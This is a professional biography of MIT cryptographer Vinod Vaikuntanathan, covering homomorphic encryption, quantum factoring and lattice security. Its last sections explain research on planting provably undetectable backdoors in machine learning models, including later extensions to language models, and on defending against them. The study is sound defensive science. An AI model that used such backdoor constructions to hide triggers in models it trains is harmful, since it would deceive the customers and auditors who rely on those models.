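# Vinod Vaikuntanathan: a professional biography, from lattice cryptography to the security of machine learning

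## Education, posts and awards

Vinod Vaikuntanathan is a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he is the Ford Foundation Professor of Engineering and a principal investigator in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). His best-known work is on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. He shared the 2022 Gödel Prize, an annual award for papers in theoretical computer science, for this work. He is also co-founder and chief cryptographer of Duality Technologies, a company in the field.

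More recently he has moved towards machine learning, which his official biography, MIT CSAIL's *Vinod Vaikuntanathan*, lists among his current interests. He taught a course on cryptography and machine learning in spring 2026, and that August he co-founded a nonprofit institute on the safety of superintelligent AI. People who rely on a trained model want to know that it will not misbehave on an untested input, including one that a hostile developer prepared for. Testing alone cannot give that assurance, because the possible inputs far outnumber any test set and an adversary needs only one of them. Cryptographers have reasoned about such adversaries since the early 1980s. They can show that a protection holds against every attacker with realistic computing power, and also that no realistic inspector will find a well-hidden flaw.

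### How cryptographers argue

Mail services typically encrypt email with RSA, a scheme that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented at MIT in the 1970s. According to MIT's *Toward a code-breaking quantum computer* (2024), RSA rests on the idea that no computer can factor a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 digits, in a reasonable time. Nobody has done so yet, which is somewhat reassuring, but cryptographers want an argument that also covers attacks nobody has thought of.

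Such an argument starts with a definition of security. For email the usual one is a guessing game: the eavesdropper names two messages, say "yes" and "no", receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient algorithm A, the difference

|Pr[A(Enc("yes")) = 1] − Pr[A(Enc("no")) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The two encryptions are then *computationally indistinguishable*. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could still tell them apart, but nobody with a feasible amount of computing can do much better than toss a coin.

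Nobody knows how to prove, without assumptions, that a public-key scheme meets this definition. Cryptographers therefore start from a *hardness assumption*, an unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given mathematical problem. They then give a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve that problem.

Michael Rabin's encryption scheme, a relative of RSA, has a short reduction from factoring for a weaker security goal, that an eavesdropper cannot recover a randomly chosen message. The sender encrypts a number x as the remainder when x² is divided by N, the product of two secret odd primes. Suppose an attacker has a program that undoes this by finding square roots modulo N. The attacker picks a random x and gives the program only its square. The square normally has four roots, and nothing in it shows which one the attacker started from. So about half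 the time the program returns a root y that is neither x nor N − x, and then x − y shares exactly one prime factor with N. For example, if N = 35 and x = 3, the square is 9. If the program returns 17, the difference is 14, which shares the factor 7 with 35. Any program that reads these messages can therefore be used to factor N. Nobody has found a reduction showing that inverting RSA itself is as hard as factoring, so cryptographers assume directly that RSA is hard to invert.

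All such proofs depend on a condition that can fail. In a panel remark quoted in MIT CSAIL's *The Future of Cryptography with Professor Vinod Vaikuntanathan*, Vaikuntanathan said that nearly all the public-key cryptography in everyday use depends on factoring or a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A large quantum computer would solve both efficiently.

### Studies and doctoral thesis

Vaikuntanathan earned a BTech in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 2003, then a master's degree in 2005 and a doctorate in 2009, both from MIT. His doctoral adviser was Shafi Goldwasser, who introduced the indistinguishability definition of secure encryption with Silvio Micali in the 1980s.

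Vaikuntanathan's thesis, *Randomized Algorithms for Reliable Broadcast* (Vaikuntanathan, 2009), studied how the honest members of a network can agree when other members cheat, a problem from distributed computing. On a network where every message goes from one person to another, a dishonest sender can tell different recipients different things. A reliable broadcast channel would prevent this, because each recipient would know that everyone else had received the same message. The internet has no such channel, so the members have to simulate one. The thesis did not involve lattices, the mathematical objects behind most of his later reputation, and he left his other graduate-school papers out of it.

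The thesis approaches this through an equivalent problem, Byzantine agreement, which Pease, Shostak and Lamport defined in 1980. Each of n members starts with a value and must end with one. All honest members must end with the same value, and if they all start with the same value, they must end with that one. Such a protocol also gives reliable broadcast, because the sender can send the message to everyone and the members can then run the protocol on what they received.

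The adversary in the thesis is about as strong as one can define. It controls up to t members, sees every message and every member's coin tosses so far, and has unlimited computing power, so encryption is useless against it. Earlier work had shown that agreement is impossible without extra set-up once a third of the members cheat, and that any protocol without randomness needs t + 1 rounds of messages. The best previous randomized protocol in this setting, by Chor and Coan, took an expected O(n / log n) rounds. Vaikuntanathan's two protocols, joint work with Goldwasser, Michael Ben-Or and Elan Pavlov, reduce this to O(log n), an exponential improvement. One tolerates just under a quarter of the members cheating and the other just under a third, which is essentially the most possible. King, Saia, Sanwalani and Vee separately reached a somewhat weaker bound, polylogarithmic in n, at about the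 same time.

The problem was partly circular. Good methods already existed for tossing a shared coin and for electing a small committee at random, so that cheats could not pack it. But they all assumed a broadcast channel, and Vaikuntanathan had to rebuild them without one in his thesis. The thesis also describes a compiler, based on a technique he called "auditing", that takes a protocol able to withstand members crashing and makes it withstand members who lie.

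The main results of his thesis need no hardness assumption, unlike nearly all his later work. Only an extension that tolerates cheating by up to half the members needs one, because it uses digital signatures, which an adversary with unlimited computing power could forge. The thesis was one of three that year to win MIT's George M. Sprowls Award for the best doctoral theses in computer science. According to MIT CSAIL's *Students Honored for Outstanding Doctoral Theses*, it was also to go forward for the Association for Computing Machinery's dissertation award.

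### Posts

Vaikuntanathan's first post was a Josef Raviv postdoctoral fellowship at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, from 2008 to 2010. His MIT thesis is dated February 2009, with a signature dated January 30, so he must have joined IBM before formally finishing his degree. The cryptographer Ran Canetti had already hosted him at IBM Research in the summers of 2006 and 2007.

He then spent a year at Microsoft Research in Redmond (2010 to 2011) and two years on the faculty of the University of Toronto. MIT CSAIL's *Teaching* lists his Toronto courses from fall 2011, when he taught lattices in cryptography, to spring 2013. He joined the MIT faculty as an assistant professor in September 2013 and became an associate professor in July 2015. His page at MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS), *Vinod Vaikuntanathan*, links to an announcement of new chairs that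 took effect on July 1, 2024, so his present chair probably dates from then.

Since April 2026, Vaikuntanathan has also led algorithms research at the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab with Vasileios Kalantzis of IBM Research, as MIT Physics reported. The lab is a joint venture between MIT and IBM, his first employer. It grew out of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and adds quantum computing to that lab's research on AI, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). Its three focus areas, AI, algorithms and quantum, each have one lead from MIT and one from IBM.

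### Honours

His early awards are typical of a promising researcher. An older version of his biography, MIT CSAIL's *Vinod Vaikuntanathan*, lists a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2013, followed in 2014 by a Microsoft Faculty Fellowship and a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation. He also received a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Vaikuntanathan won MIT's Harold E. Edgerton Faculty Achievement Award, which is for faculty without tenure, in 2018. (Some MIT pages give the year as 2017, presumably because the award belongs to the academic year 2017–18, but MIT Faculty Governance's official list, *Harold E. Edgerton Faculty Achievement Award Recipients*, has 2018.) The committee cited both his research and his lectures, and noted that the best homomorphic encryption of the day used methods he had invented, which were many orders of magnitude more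 efficient than earlier ones. MIT News' *Vinod Vaikuntanathan wins Edgerton Faculty Award* quotes a senior colleague's nomination letter, which called him "widely considered the best cryptographer of his generation". Superlatives are normal in such letters, but readers can check the committee's technical claim about efficiency against the literature.

In 2023 the Simons Foundation named him a Simons Investigator, an award that gives theoretical scientists long-term research funding. The foundation's citation, reprinted in *Congrats to Three Colleagues* (2023), lists homomorphic encryption and lattices first, then his newer interest in quantum computing, statistics and machine learning. In 2024 he received a MacVicar Faculty Fellowship, a ten-year appointment for undergraduate teaching. By then he had taught all three of the department's undergraduate subjects in theoretical computer science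 and won the School of Engineering's 2016 Spira teaching award. In MIT EECS's *2024 MacVicar Faculty Fellows named*, his colleague Srini Devadas praised him for reworking the department's cryptography course every year rather than reusing old material.

Vaikuntanathan won a Guggenheim Fellowship, which funds independent work, in April 2026. The foundation chose 223 fellows from almost 5,000 applicants, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates awarded 2026 Guggenheim Fellowships*. *Vinod Vaikuntanathan earns 2026 Guggenheim Fellowship*, published by his department, MIT EECS, describes a line of research that leads from cryptography towards machine learning, in which he has used insights from lattices to settle open questions about how much computation certain statistical problems require. One such problem is learning a mixture of bell-shaped distributions from samples. The International Association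 for Cryptologic Research also made him a fellow in 2026. His other honours include a distinguished alumnus award from IIT Madras (2024) and test-of-time awards from two leading conferences, FOCS and CRYPTO, for older papers of lasting influence.

### Factoring with quantum computers

He also won a best paper award at CRYPTO in 2024 for a paper on attacking cryptography. According to the publication list of his co-author, the MIT graduate student Seyoon Ragavan, the paper was "Space-efficient and noise-robust quantum factoring".

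Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor an n-bit number N with a circuit of roughly n² elementary operations, or gates, on roughly n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. In August 2023 Oded Regev of New York University cut the gates to about n^1.5, but his circuit needed about n^1.5 qubits because it squared numbers repeatedly. A quantum computer can perform only reversible steps, and squaring modulo N is not easily reversible, so each new square took up more memory. Ragavan and Vaikuntanathan (2023), in *Space-Efficient and Noise-Robust Quantum Factoring*, replaced squaring with multiplication by building up exponents along the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Their circuit holds two successive powers in two registers and alternately multiplies each into the other. They also changed the ordinary computation that follows the quantum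 runs so that it can use lattice methods to filter out a constant fraction of corrupted results.

| Circuit | Numbers it factors | Gates per run | Qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor (1994) | any | n² | n |
| Regev (2023) | any | n^1.5 | n^1.5 |
| Ragavan and Vaikuntanathan | any | n^1.5 | n |

*Growth with the length n of the number in bits, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.*

For a real key of 2,048 bits, the new circuit uses at least 13 times fewer qubits than Regev's, but its total of about 10n qubits is still several times what the best versions of Shor's circuit need. It must also run about √n times, so the total number of operations is no smaller than Shor's. Like Regev's algorithm, it relies on an unproved number-theoretic conjecture. Ragavan told MIT in 2024 that the gains appeared only for numbers much longer than 2,048 bits. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2024)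 objected that even this comparison "hasn't been justified", because it left out earlier work on error correction.

*The Jacobi Factoring Circuit*, a follow-up paper by Kahanamoku-Meyer, Ragavan and colleagues (2024), describes a quantum circuit that factors numbers of the form P²Q with a nearly linear number of gates. When Q has a suitable size, the circuit needs only about n^(2/3) qubits. The method does not threaten RSA keys, which are products of two different primes. Its most likely use is as a test in which the owner of a quantum computer could prove that the machine works by factoring a number that a sceptic has chosen.

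The estimated size of a quantum computer that could break RSA has fallen a long way. In 2024 the usual figure was 20 million qubits, while the largest machines had about 1,100. Better error-correcting codes later led to a far lower estimate, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, judged entirely plausible, though he had not checked the details. In April 2026 the physicist Nikolas Breuckmann told Quanta Magazine (2026) that people with secrets had "better start looking for alternatives". The leading alternatives rest on lattice problems, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm.

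## Lattice cryptography, computing on encrypted data and Duality Technologies

Vaikuntanathan's work on lattices led him to homomorphic encryption. He told MIT CSAIL that he had thought about homomorphic encryption for several years before he and his colleagues found a way to build it on a lattice problem called learning with errors. He later used the same lattice problem in his work on machine learning.

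A lattice is a regular grid of points. On graph paper, anyone can find the grid point nearest to a pencil mark. The lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions, and their public descriptions use long, slanted steps between points, which make it hard to tell where the points lie. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the lattice point nearest to a given position, or the shortest step between two lattice points, even with a quantum computer.

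### Learning with errors

Oded Regev, whose factoring circuit Ragavan and Vaikuntanathan later improved, introduced the learning with errors problem (LWE) in 2005. The problem is to find a secret list s of n whole numbers from many published equations. Each equation consists of a random list a and the value b = a·s + e, where a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries, e is a small random error, and all arithmetic is modulo some number q. Without the errors, school algebra could normally recover s from n equations. The errors make this method fail because each step combines several equations and enlarges their errors, until the results are useless. Geometrically, the error-free values would form a point of a lattice, and the published values form a point slightly off it.

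The LWE assumption is that the values b are computationally indistinguishable from random numbers. Reductions by Regev and by Chris Peikert show that anyone who could solve random instances of LWE could also find short vectors in any lattice, even the hardest. Factoring has no such guarantee, since some large numbers are much easier to factor than others. Regev won the 2018 Gödel Prize for the paper. The citation, quoted in the Courant Institute's *Oded Regev receives Gödel Prize*, described LWE as a "simple and yet amazingly versatile foundation" for cryptography.

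To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the sender picks a random a and a small e and sends the pair (a, b), where

b = a·s + 2e + m (mod q).

The recipient, who knows s, subtracts a·s to get 2e + m, which is odd if the bit m was 1 and even if it was 0.

Suppose q = 101 and the secret is the single number s = 13. (An eavesdropper could try all 101 keys, which is why real keys have hundreds of entries.) To decrypt the ciphertext (20, 61), the recipient computes 20 × 13 = 260, which is 58 modulo 101, and then 61 − 58 = 3. For (7, 90), the recipient computes 7 × 13 = 91 and then 90 − 91 = −1. Both results are odd, so both ciphertexts encrypt 1.

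Someone without the key can add the two ciphertexts entry by entry and get (27, 50). This decrypts to 50 − 48 = 2, which is even and so stands for 0. That is correct, because 1 + 1 is 0 when only odd and even count. Multiplication takes more work. Decrypting (a, b) means evaluating b − a·s, so the product of the two ciphertexts is

(61 − 20s)(90 − 7s) = 36 − 5s + 39s² (mod 101).

At s = 13 this equals −3, which is odd, so the product stands for 1. Any program can be broken down into additions and multiplications of bits, so a scheme that allowed both without limit could compute anything.

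The limit comes from the numbers left over on decryption, which cryptographers call noise. Decryption works only while the noise stays between −50 and 50, because beyond that it wraps around modulo 101. Adding two ciphertexts at most doubles the noise, but multiplying them multiplies their noise. Squaring the ciphertext (20, 61) raises the noise from 3 to 9, and squaring again raises it to 81. Modulo 101, 81 becomes −20, which is even, so the recipient reads 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

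### Gentry's scheme and what it left open

Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978. For three decades nobody could perform more than a few kinds of operation on such data. Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described the first plausible fully homomorphic scheme in 2009.

His central idea, bootstrapping, relies on the fact that decryption is itself a computation. The public key includes an encrypted copy of the secret key. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the worker uses this encrypted key to run the decryption program on it, without seeing the bit it encrypts. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit, with only the noise that the decryption program adds, so the computation can continue. For this to work, the scheme must be able to run its own decryption program, plus at least one further operation, before the noise grows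 too large.

Gentry's scheme could not do so on its own. He had to "squash" its decryption program by publishing a hint, a large set of numbers in which a small secret subset adds up to the key. Security then also depended on the assumption that nobody could find the subset. The scheme was very slow, and it used ideal lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes multiplication possible but which cryptographers understood much less well than lattices in general.

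In 2008, Vaikuntanathan, Gentry and Peikert showed how someone who knows a secret short description of a lattice can produce short vectors on request without revealing the secret. The signature scheme Falcon is based on this method. In 2010, Vaikuntanathan, Gentry, Marten van Dijk and Shai Halevi built a homomorphic scheme from whole numbers. It was much easier to understand than Gentry's first scheme but relied on the same assumption about hidden subsets.

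### The two prize-winning papers

*Efficient Fully Homomorphic Encryption from (Standard) LWE* (Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan, 2011) used neither ideal lattices nor the hidden subset. Zvika Brakerski is a cryptographer at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel.

They first had to remove the s² term. In the toy example, multiplying two ciphertexts gives three coefficients instead of two. With a secret of n entries, it gives roughly n²/2 instead of n + 1, and further multiplications increase the number again. Their solution, *relinearization*, is to publish encryptions of s and s² under a new key t. An encryption of s² is a pair (a′, b′) for which b′ − a′·t almost equals s². The worker can replace s² with that expression, and do the same for s. The result contains only t, with no squares, so it is an ordinary ciphertext under the new key.

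The published encryption of s² contains a small error, and multiplying it by 39, the coefficient of s² in the example, would multiply the error by 39 too. So the key's owner also publishes encryptions of 2s², 4s², 8s² and so on. Since 39 = 32 + 4 + 2 + 1, the worker can add the encryptions of 32s², 4s², 2s² and s², and only four small errors enter the result. Each multiplication uses up one key, so the owner publishes a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next.

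This gave a scheme that could do a limited number of multiplications, but it still could not run its own decryption program. Decryption, written as a polynomial in the bits of the key, has a degree of at least n, while the scheme could only handle degrees up to about n^ε, for a constant ε below 1. Increasing n raises both figures but never closes the gap. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan noticed that relinearization still works when the new key is much shorter than the old one and, with some scaling and rounding, uses a much smaller modulus. They called this *dimension-modulus reduction*. The worker computes on data encrypted under a long key of n entries, then converts the result to a short key of k entries before bootstrapping. The degree of decryption now depends on k, while the degree the scheme can handle depends on n, so the designer can make n a large enough power of k for bootstrapping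 to work. Gentry and Halevi independently found another way to avoid squashing at about the same time, but only Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan reduced the security assumption to plain LWE.

LWE alone is enough only for "leveled" schemes, in which the designer fixes the maximum depth of the computation in advance and the public key grows with that depth. Removing the limit also requires assuming that it is safe to encrypt a key under itself.

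The 2011 scheme was no faster than its predecessors, because it still needed bootstrapping at the same points. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping* (2012), Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan renamed that scheme's scaling step *modulus switching* and applied it after every multiplication. To go from modulus q to a smaller modulus p, with both odd, the worker multiplies each entry of the ciphertext by p/q and rounds to the nearest whole number with the same parity as the original entry. This leaves the encrypted bit unchanged. The noise shrinks by the factor p/q, apart from a small rounding error that depends on the size of the key's entries. The worker does not need the key to do this.

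It looks like a poor bargain, since the modulus shrinks as much as the noise. But the next multiplication squares the noise, and squaring a small number does far less damage than squaring a large one. Suppose that fresh ciphertexts have noise B = 10 and that the computation has L = 5 levels of multiplication:

| Levels done | Noise without switching | Noise with switching | Modulus left with switching |
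|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10^6 |
| 1 | 10^2 | 10 | 10^5 |
| 2 | 10^4 | 10 | 10^4 |
| 3 | 10^8 | 10 | 10^3 |
| 4 | 10^16 | 10 | 10^2 |
| 5 | 10^32 | 10 | 10 |

*Orders of magnitude only; a working scheme starts with a somewhat larger modulus, so that the last ciphertext can still be decrypted.*

Switching reduces the required modulus from more than B^(2^L) to about B^(L+1), here from 10^32 to 10^6. A modulus of a given length therefore allows exponentially more levels, and bootstrapping becomes optional. Brakerski and colleagues kept bootstrapping for very deep computations, where it saves time.

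They expressed running time in terms of the security parameter λ, chosen so that known attacks take about 2^λ steps. Earlier schemes needed at least λ^3.5 steps for each operation on encrypted bits, while theirs needs about λ². For λ = 100, that is about 10,000 steps instead of at least 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which are large in practice.

These figures are for ring-LWE, a variant in which the secret is a polynomial instead of a list of numbers. With n = 1,000 and a 30-bit modulus, plain LWE needs about 15 billion numbers to relinearize a single level. The ring version has only one s² term, as in the toy example, and needs about 120,000. So the efficient form of the scheme brought back some of the algebraic structure that the 2011 paper had removed.

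Both papers won the 2022 Gödel Prize, which the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) awards jointly with an American association. The citation in EATCS's *The 2022 Gödel Prize* credits them with "transformative contributions to cryptography" and with leading to "a new generation of practically efficient FHE". It also notes that Gentry's 2009 construction was limited in both efficiency and security.

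### Attacks on lattices in 2026

All of this depends on lattice problems staying hard, and AI systems tested that assumption in 2026. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. According to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this reduced the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition, as Developpez.com's *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* (2026) reported.

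The attack does not affect LWE. HAWK relies instead on the lattice isomorphism problem, which involves finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the team had wanted to explore "a completely new direction". In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) pointed out that the attack does not carry over to Falcon either. He was more worried that it needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

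A result that Anthropic released on November 30, 2026 comes closer. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some versions of ring-LWE and of module-LWE, a related problem in which the secret consists of several polynomials. For polynomials of degree n, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), far slower than exponentially. Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for setting up encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on module-LWE. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) counts 132 computer-checked statements in the four papers Anthropic released that day.

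Vaikuntanathan belongs to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who assessed the findings. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack poses no practical threat to the two standards. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. The attack gains its advantage as n grows, but these standards keep n at 256 and add polynomials to increase security. Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack mattered only in a world with "quantum computers larger than the Earth or more", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

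Efficient homomorphic encryption is probably more exposed in the long run than the two standards. The ring version of the 2012 scheme uses the same kind of polynomial ring, and its secret is a single polynomial. Larger computations also require a larger n. The group's statement does not estimate how much computation an attack would take in this case.

Anthropic found no better attack, classical or quantum, on plain LWE, and its other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. The group called this "meaningful evidence" for their security against quantum computers. An earlier concern is not fully resolved. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft that claimed a fast quantum solution to the dihedral coset problem, which is closely linked to lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem against his approach and said they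 knew of no meaningful way around it. Simon posted a revised version in October, and the three have not withdrawn their result.

The review group recommends going ahead with the move to post-quantum encryption, using hybrids of different schemes and standardizing more alternatives. Vaikuntanathan had given similar advice before. He told MIT CSAIL he was worried that lattices were "the only game in town". He said that if he were updating a system, he would choose a hybrid that stays secure as long as either the old or the new scheme holds, despite the extra expense.

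### Duality Technologies and encrypted computing in practice

Vaikuntanathan co-founded Duality Technologies in 2016 with his former adviser Goldwasser, the computer scientist Kurt Rohloff, and two people from the technology industry, Alon Kaufman and Rina Shainski. The company sells software that lets organisations such as hospitals, banks and government agencies analyse each other's data without seeing it. Its researchers also help develop OpenFHE, a free library of homomorphic encryption schemes. In November 2026, the review group's membership list still included Duality among Vaikuntanathan's affiliations.

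The Weizmann Institute's *Improving security in the cloud* (December 2011) suggested that a third party could run large medical studies on encrypted patient records, and that optimized versions of the new system might be hundreds or even thousands of times faster than Gentry's. Ravit Geva and colleagues, among them Vaikuntanathan, Goldwasser and several Duality researchers, tried such a study on cancer data in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used a multiparty form of homomorphic encryption, in which institutions pool their encrypted records and none can decrypt them alone. Their tools compute survival statistics, fit logistic regressions and produce common summary figures. The team reported high accuracy and practical running times on real datasets. These standard statistical methods require much less computation than training a large neural network,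 and Duality had an obvious interest in the outcome.

Neural networks are harder to run on encrypted inputs. In 2018 Vaikuntanathan, Chiraag Juvekar and Anantha Chandrakasan presented GAZELLE, a system in which a server classifies a client's image without seeing it and the client does not learn the server's network. A neural network alternates between large sums of products and simple non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Homomorphic encryption handles the sums well, but a comparison with zero takes many multiplications. GAZELLE therefore switched to garbled circuits for the non-linear steps, with the client and server together evaluating a scrambled version of the computation. On small image-recognition benchmarks, it was about 20 times faster than MiniONN, one of the best earlier systems to mix techniques in this way, and about a thousand times faster than CryptoNets,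 which used homomorphic encryption alone. However, the client had to stay online and exchange a lot of data with the server.

Any purely homomorphic system still requires extra storage and computation. An encrypted bit takes up far more space than a plain one, although Brakerski and colleagues showed how to reduce the space needed per value by packing many values into one ciphertext. Each multiplication requires relinearization and usually a modulus switch. Bootstrapping takes even more computation, because the computer has to run the whole decryption program with every bit of the key replaced by a ciphertext. A program running on encrypted data also cannot take shortcuts that depend on the data. For example, a search on encrypted records has to go through all of them, because the computer cannot detect a match and stop there.

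## Hidden backdoors in machine learning models: proofs and experiments

Vaikuntanathan's work on GAZELLE in 2018 was about keeping data and models private. By 2019 he was also working on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. A classifier is robust if such small changes do not affect its answers. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) constructed tasks for which an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also proved that anyone who found such a task could build a one-way function from it. They would be surprised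 if ordinary tasks such as recognising images had this property, so they suggested that efficient ways to learn robust classifiers for those tasks may exist but remain undiscovered.

He then used lattice problems to show that some tasks in statistics are hard. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a reduction from LWE to a version that uses continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. So if LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can estimate a mixture of n^ε bell-shaped distributions in n dimensions, for any constant ε above 0. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) is about predicting an outcome from many features when only a few matter. It shows that any method sufficiently better than Lasso, the usual method, would also beat a standard algorithm for a lattice problem.

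### The 2022 theorems on undetectable backdoors

Between these two papers, Vaikuntanathan worked with Goldwasser, Michael Kim and Or Zamir on what a customer can check about a model someone else trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier approves or rejects each loan based on the applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on examples it withheld from the firm.

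But a dishonest firm could build in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by altering it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount. The firm could then charge applicants for telling them which digits to change. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor, because an ordinary application would almost never contain the right digits by chance.

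The formal definition compares the firm's model with the output of an honest training algorithm. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first replaces the honest training algorithm and produces a classifier g together with a key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ with

g(x′) = −g(x),

where 1 and −1 stand for the two possible decisions. The backdoor is undetectable if g is computationally indistinguishable from a classifier that the honest algorithm would have produced. In black-box detection, the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In white-box detection, the inspector has the complete description of the model, including its weights, and the training data as well.

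Goldwasser and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors exist in three cases:

| Type of detection | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| White-box | Random Fourier feature networks | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| White-box | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

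The black-box theorem is the broadest and rests on the weakest assumption that cryptographers use. It relies on digital signatures, which exist whenever one-way functions do. Even an inspector who can read the model's weights cannot find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, although the inspector might notice something unusual in the model. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that an outsider who sees many altered inputs still cannot produce a new one.

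The white-box theorems give a stronger guarantee for much simpler models. In a random Fourier feature network, a design from 2007, the training algorithm picks the weights of the single hidden layer at random and trains only the output layer. A random ReLU network is similar, but its non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero. In both cases the dishonest firm can run the agreed algorithm on the customer's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. For the Fourier networks, anyone who could tell these numbers from honest ones could solve the continuous version of LWE. Gupte and colleagues pointed out that, by their reduction, this theorem can be based on the hardness of ordinary LWE.

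Unlike with the black-box backdoor, anyone who obtains a single altered input could learn to exploit these backdoors. But the alterations can be very small. For inputs with d entries, naturally occurring adversarial examples typically require a change of size about √d, while the backdoor in Fourier networks requires only about d^ε, where ε can be any positive constant.

The white-box theorems do not cover large modern models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs need a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a pre-trained model. Later researchers extended white-box undetectability to language models using program obfuscation, which is still far too inefficient to use in practice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes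 backdoors in deep networks that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

### Why robustness is hard to certify

The 2022 result also limits what an auditor can certify. Suppose that an honest training algorithm produces perfectly robust classifiers. If the algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest firm can instead produce a classifier for which every input has an adversarial example. Any efficient test that an auditor uses must pass this classifier almost as often as the robust one, because otherwise the test would tell the two apart and the backdoor would be detectable.

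This holds for every robust training algorithm, current or future, if the test only queries the model. For tests that read the weights, the proof covers only the simple networks above. It applies to Fourier networks whose output layer the firm trains with a method designed for robustness.

Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to reduce the risk without detecting backdoors. One is for the customer to demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof does not protect against tampered random numbers unless the customer supplies them or can check that they are genuine, and producing it takes considerably more work than the training. The method suits customers who only rent computing power, because those who depend on the firm's expertise have no agreed algorithm to check.

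The customer could instead train the model a little further, but this is not guaranteed to disrupt the backdoor. For every neural network, there is another of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A dishonest firm could deliver that version.

The remaining option is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers, so that a small alteration makes little difference. This works only if the customer knows how large the alterations can be. A firm that knows the amount of noise in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations. More noise gives more protection, but too much makes the model useless even on unaltered inputs.

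### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years later, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the problem with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which appeared at the STOC conference in 2025, showed that a user can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The researchers borrow a comparison from Zamir to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

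The idea is easiest to see with a linear function. Suppose that the correct answers are f(x) = 7x (mod 101), and that a dishonest developer's model gives them for every input except 20, where it returns 0 instead of 39. The model is wrong on one input in 101, or about 1%. A user who wants the answer for 20 picks a random number r and computes

f(20 + r) − f(r)

from the model's answers. If r is 50, the model gives 86 for the input 70 and 47 for the input 50. The difference is 39, which is correct. The method fails only if one of the two queries happens to be the bad input, which means that r is 0 or 20. It therefore works for 99 of the 101 possible values of r, or 98%.

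The same reasoning applies to any linear function in this kind of arithmetic. Both r and x + r are uniformly random, so the model has only a 1% chance of being wrong on each. The user gets the right answer at least 98% of the time, even for an input the attacker chose. Three independent tries and a majority vote reduce the chance of error to about 0.1%. This technique, random self-reducibility, goes back to work in the 1980s by Goldwasser and Micali, among others.

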